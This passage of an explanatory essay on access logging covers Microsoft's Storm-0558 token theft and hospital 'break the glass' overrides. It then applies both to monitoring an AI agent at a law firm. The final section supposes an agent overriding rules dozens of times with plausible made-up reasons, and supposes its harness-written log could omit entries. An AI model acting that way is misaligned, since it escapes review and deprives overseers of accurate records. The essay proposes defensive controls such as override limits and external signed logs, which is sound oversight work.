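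Even the State Department couldn't compare tokens used with tokens issued. Its analysts had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when a program opened mailboxes in an unusual way. Like other anomaly detection, the rule could flag normal activity, and it had produced false alarms before, so the discovery depended on staff who chose to investigate anyway.

Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or compromised someone's device. It discovered only on 26 June, ten days after the State Department's report, that its identity system had not issued the tokens. After that, the comparison was easy because Microsoft's own systems no longer used the stolen key. Any token signed with it had to come from the hackers, so investigators could search for their activity with high confidence. A routine comparison of the two logs might have led Microsoft to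 the same conclusion before any customer complained.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recreated how the hackers had copied emails and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in the mailbox log. But the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organizations analysed that log in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to. Giving every customer the log would therefore have helped some victims more than others. The board recommended that cloud providers log all access to customers' business data, including access by the providers themselves, and give customers those logs at no extra charge, with at least six months of history. Microsoft had recently stopped charging for such detailed logs.

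Microsoft had no logs showing how or when the hackers stole the key. The intrusion may also have begun before the published date of 15 May, since logs were usually kept for only 30 days. The board recommended that providers log all access to such keys and keep those logs until at least two years after a key expires.

### Checking the issuer's record at the time of use

A provider can compare the two sides before an audit. After an earlier attack, Google redesigned its identity system to give each credential, as far as possible, a unique identifier when it is issued. Google stores the identifier in a database and can later confirm that it issued the credential. If a mail service checks such a database each time someone presents a token, it can refuse token 512 at 09:07. The board notes that this isn't possible for outside companies' services that rely on a cloud provider's sign-in system.

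The check also can't catch a stolen token that the provider itself issued. In 2021, Storm-0558 captured a Microsoft engineer's token and used it to enter Microsoft's corporate network. If Microsoft had compared its records, it would have found a valid token issued to a real employee, with a matching entry in each log. For such thefts, the board recommends tying each token to one session or request so that a thief can't reuse it elsewhere.

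### Emergency access in hospitals

Certificates and tokens have a clear rule, and a mismatch is nearly always a fault, but hospitals have to allow for mismatches that can save lives. A doctor may urgently need a record that the rules don't let them open, so many hospitals let staff override the block, known as "breaking the glass". The system logs the override, and someone can check later whether it was justified.

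São João hospital in Porto introduced such a system in May 2009 for reports containing genetic information. Portuguese law limits these to specialists in genetics. The hospital's ethics commission and board of directors decided who belonged to the authorized group, and the record system logged every access in a separate database. Anyone outside the group who tried to open a report saw a warning and had to give a reason before continuing. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, counted what staff did before and after the change:

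| | November 2007 to April 2009 | May 2009 to December 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports opened by the authorized group | 159 | 567 |
| Reports opened by other staff | 842 | 3,071, all by override |
| Attempts that other staff abandoned at the warning | No warning yet | 2,537 |
| Other staff's share of all openings | 84% | 84% |

The warning had some effect, since staff outside the group gave up on 45% of their attempts, but their share of all the openings did not change. The permission covered only 16% of actual use, so it did not describe how the hospital worked. The emergency route had become the normal one.

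The reasons staff gave suggest an out-of-date list more often than snooping. Staff chose "urgency" for 40% of overrides and, for 27%, the option stating that they belonged, or should belong, to the authorized group. About half of those who typed their own reason wrote that they had ordered the test themselves. One of the three most frequent users of the override claimed to belong in the group all 131 times. A reviewer who read those entries could have asked the ethics commission to add this person or tell them to stop. In 2011 and 2012, this person was still outside the group and still overriding the block.

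Staff overrode the block about 70 times a month, or three or four times per working day, which one person could have reviewed. Ferreira and colleagues list as open questions whether the hospital was checking the reasons and, if so, how, when and by whom.

Auditing is harder in larger systems. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined a hospital's access logs and found that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was also too large to audit properly. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, say that someone must check for abuse when staff authorize their own access, but that such access produces so much data that it is hard to identify the legitimate uses by hand.

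In their master's thesis, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, Magnussen and Stavik simulated the work of reviewing overrides at a large Norwegian hospital. They concluded that checking every override was not feasible, and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job. They favoured changing the permissions so that staff get access to a patient's record when they take part in that patient's treatment, instead of access to a whole ward's records. This would probably leave fewer overrides to review.

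### How far review can keep up

Software can also choose which log entries people read. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) used a week of data from one large system, with 8 million accesses. At one minute each, reviewing them all would take more than 3,300 people working full time, and even a 1% sample would take 33. Hospitals therefore use rules that flag risky patterns, such as a staff member opening a relative's or colleague's record. According to the paper, researchers had done little to test whether these rules find real misuse. It examined how many of the flagged accesses had an ordinary clinical explanation, such as the colleague being a patient on the staff member's ward.

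Reviewers also need a standard for judging log entries. IMY, the Swedish privacy regulator, looked at how care providers check their logs and considers these checks ineffective unless the provider has given reviewers guidelines on what may count as unauthorized access. Without guidelines, two reviewers could read the same entry and disagree about whether "urgency" was a good enough reason.

Some evidence suggests that a quick response works. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* covers 444 hospital employees whom a monitoring system flagged in 2018 for opening records without authorization. An email warning sent the same night was 95% effective in preventing repeat violations, while many employees who received no warning did it again. The trial took place at one medical centre, was not randomized, and can't show how many people the system failed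 to flag. Still, an email costs far less than an investigation and reaches the employee before a habit forms.

### What changes with an AI agent

In Porto, being asked for a reason led staff to abandon nearly half of their override attempts. Staff had jobs and reputations to lose, and there is no evidence that an agent would hesitate in the same way. A language model can also write a plausible reason for every override, and an agent could make 70 overrides in a few minutes instead of a month.

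The law firm could reserve overrides for people. If it lets the agent make them, it could limit the number to what staff can read. If a reviewer has time to read 20 a day, the gate would refuse the twenty-first until the next morning. That would sometimes delay useful work, but the hospital studies suggest that without a limit, nobody would check the firm's log of exceptions. If the agent keeps overriding the same rule for the same reason, someone should decide whether the rule is wrong. The Porto hospital might have done this for the person who claimed 131 times to belong in the group.

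Permissions also differ in how precisely they are worded. A CAA record names a CA and a token can carry an identifier, so software can look for an exact match. An instruction such as "Tidy up the folder" contains nothing to match in this way. It is closer to the hospital's "urgency", and the firm would need something like the guidelines that IMY recommends. Before the agent starts, someone could write down a few examples, such as that renaming a lease counts as tidying but deleting one does not. A reviewer would still have to judge anything the examples don't cover.

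Finally, an agent's harness usually writes the agent's log, while neither the hackers nor the hospital staff wrote the logs of their access. Certificates are a closer parallel, because a CA like Fina can submit its own certificates to the logs and could leave one out. Browsers remove most of the benefit of omitting one by refusing certificates without proof of logging. The firm could copy this rule by having its mail gateway reject any agent email that lacks a signed receipt from a log outside the harness. The rule would cover only the routes that enforce it, just as an unlogged certificate would work in a program that doesn't require proof.
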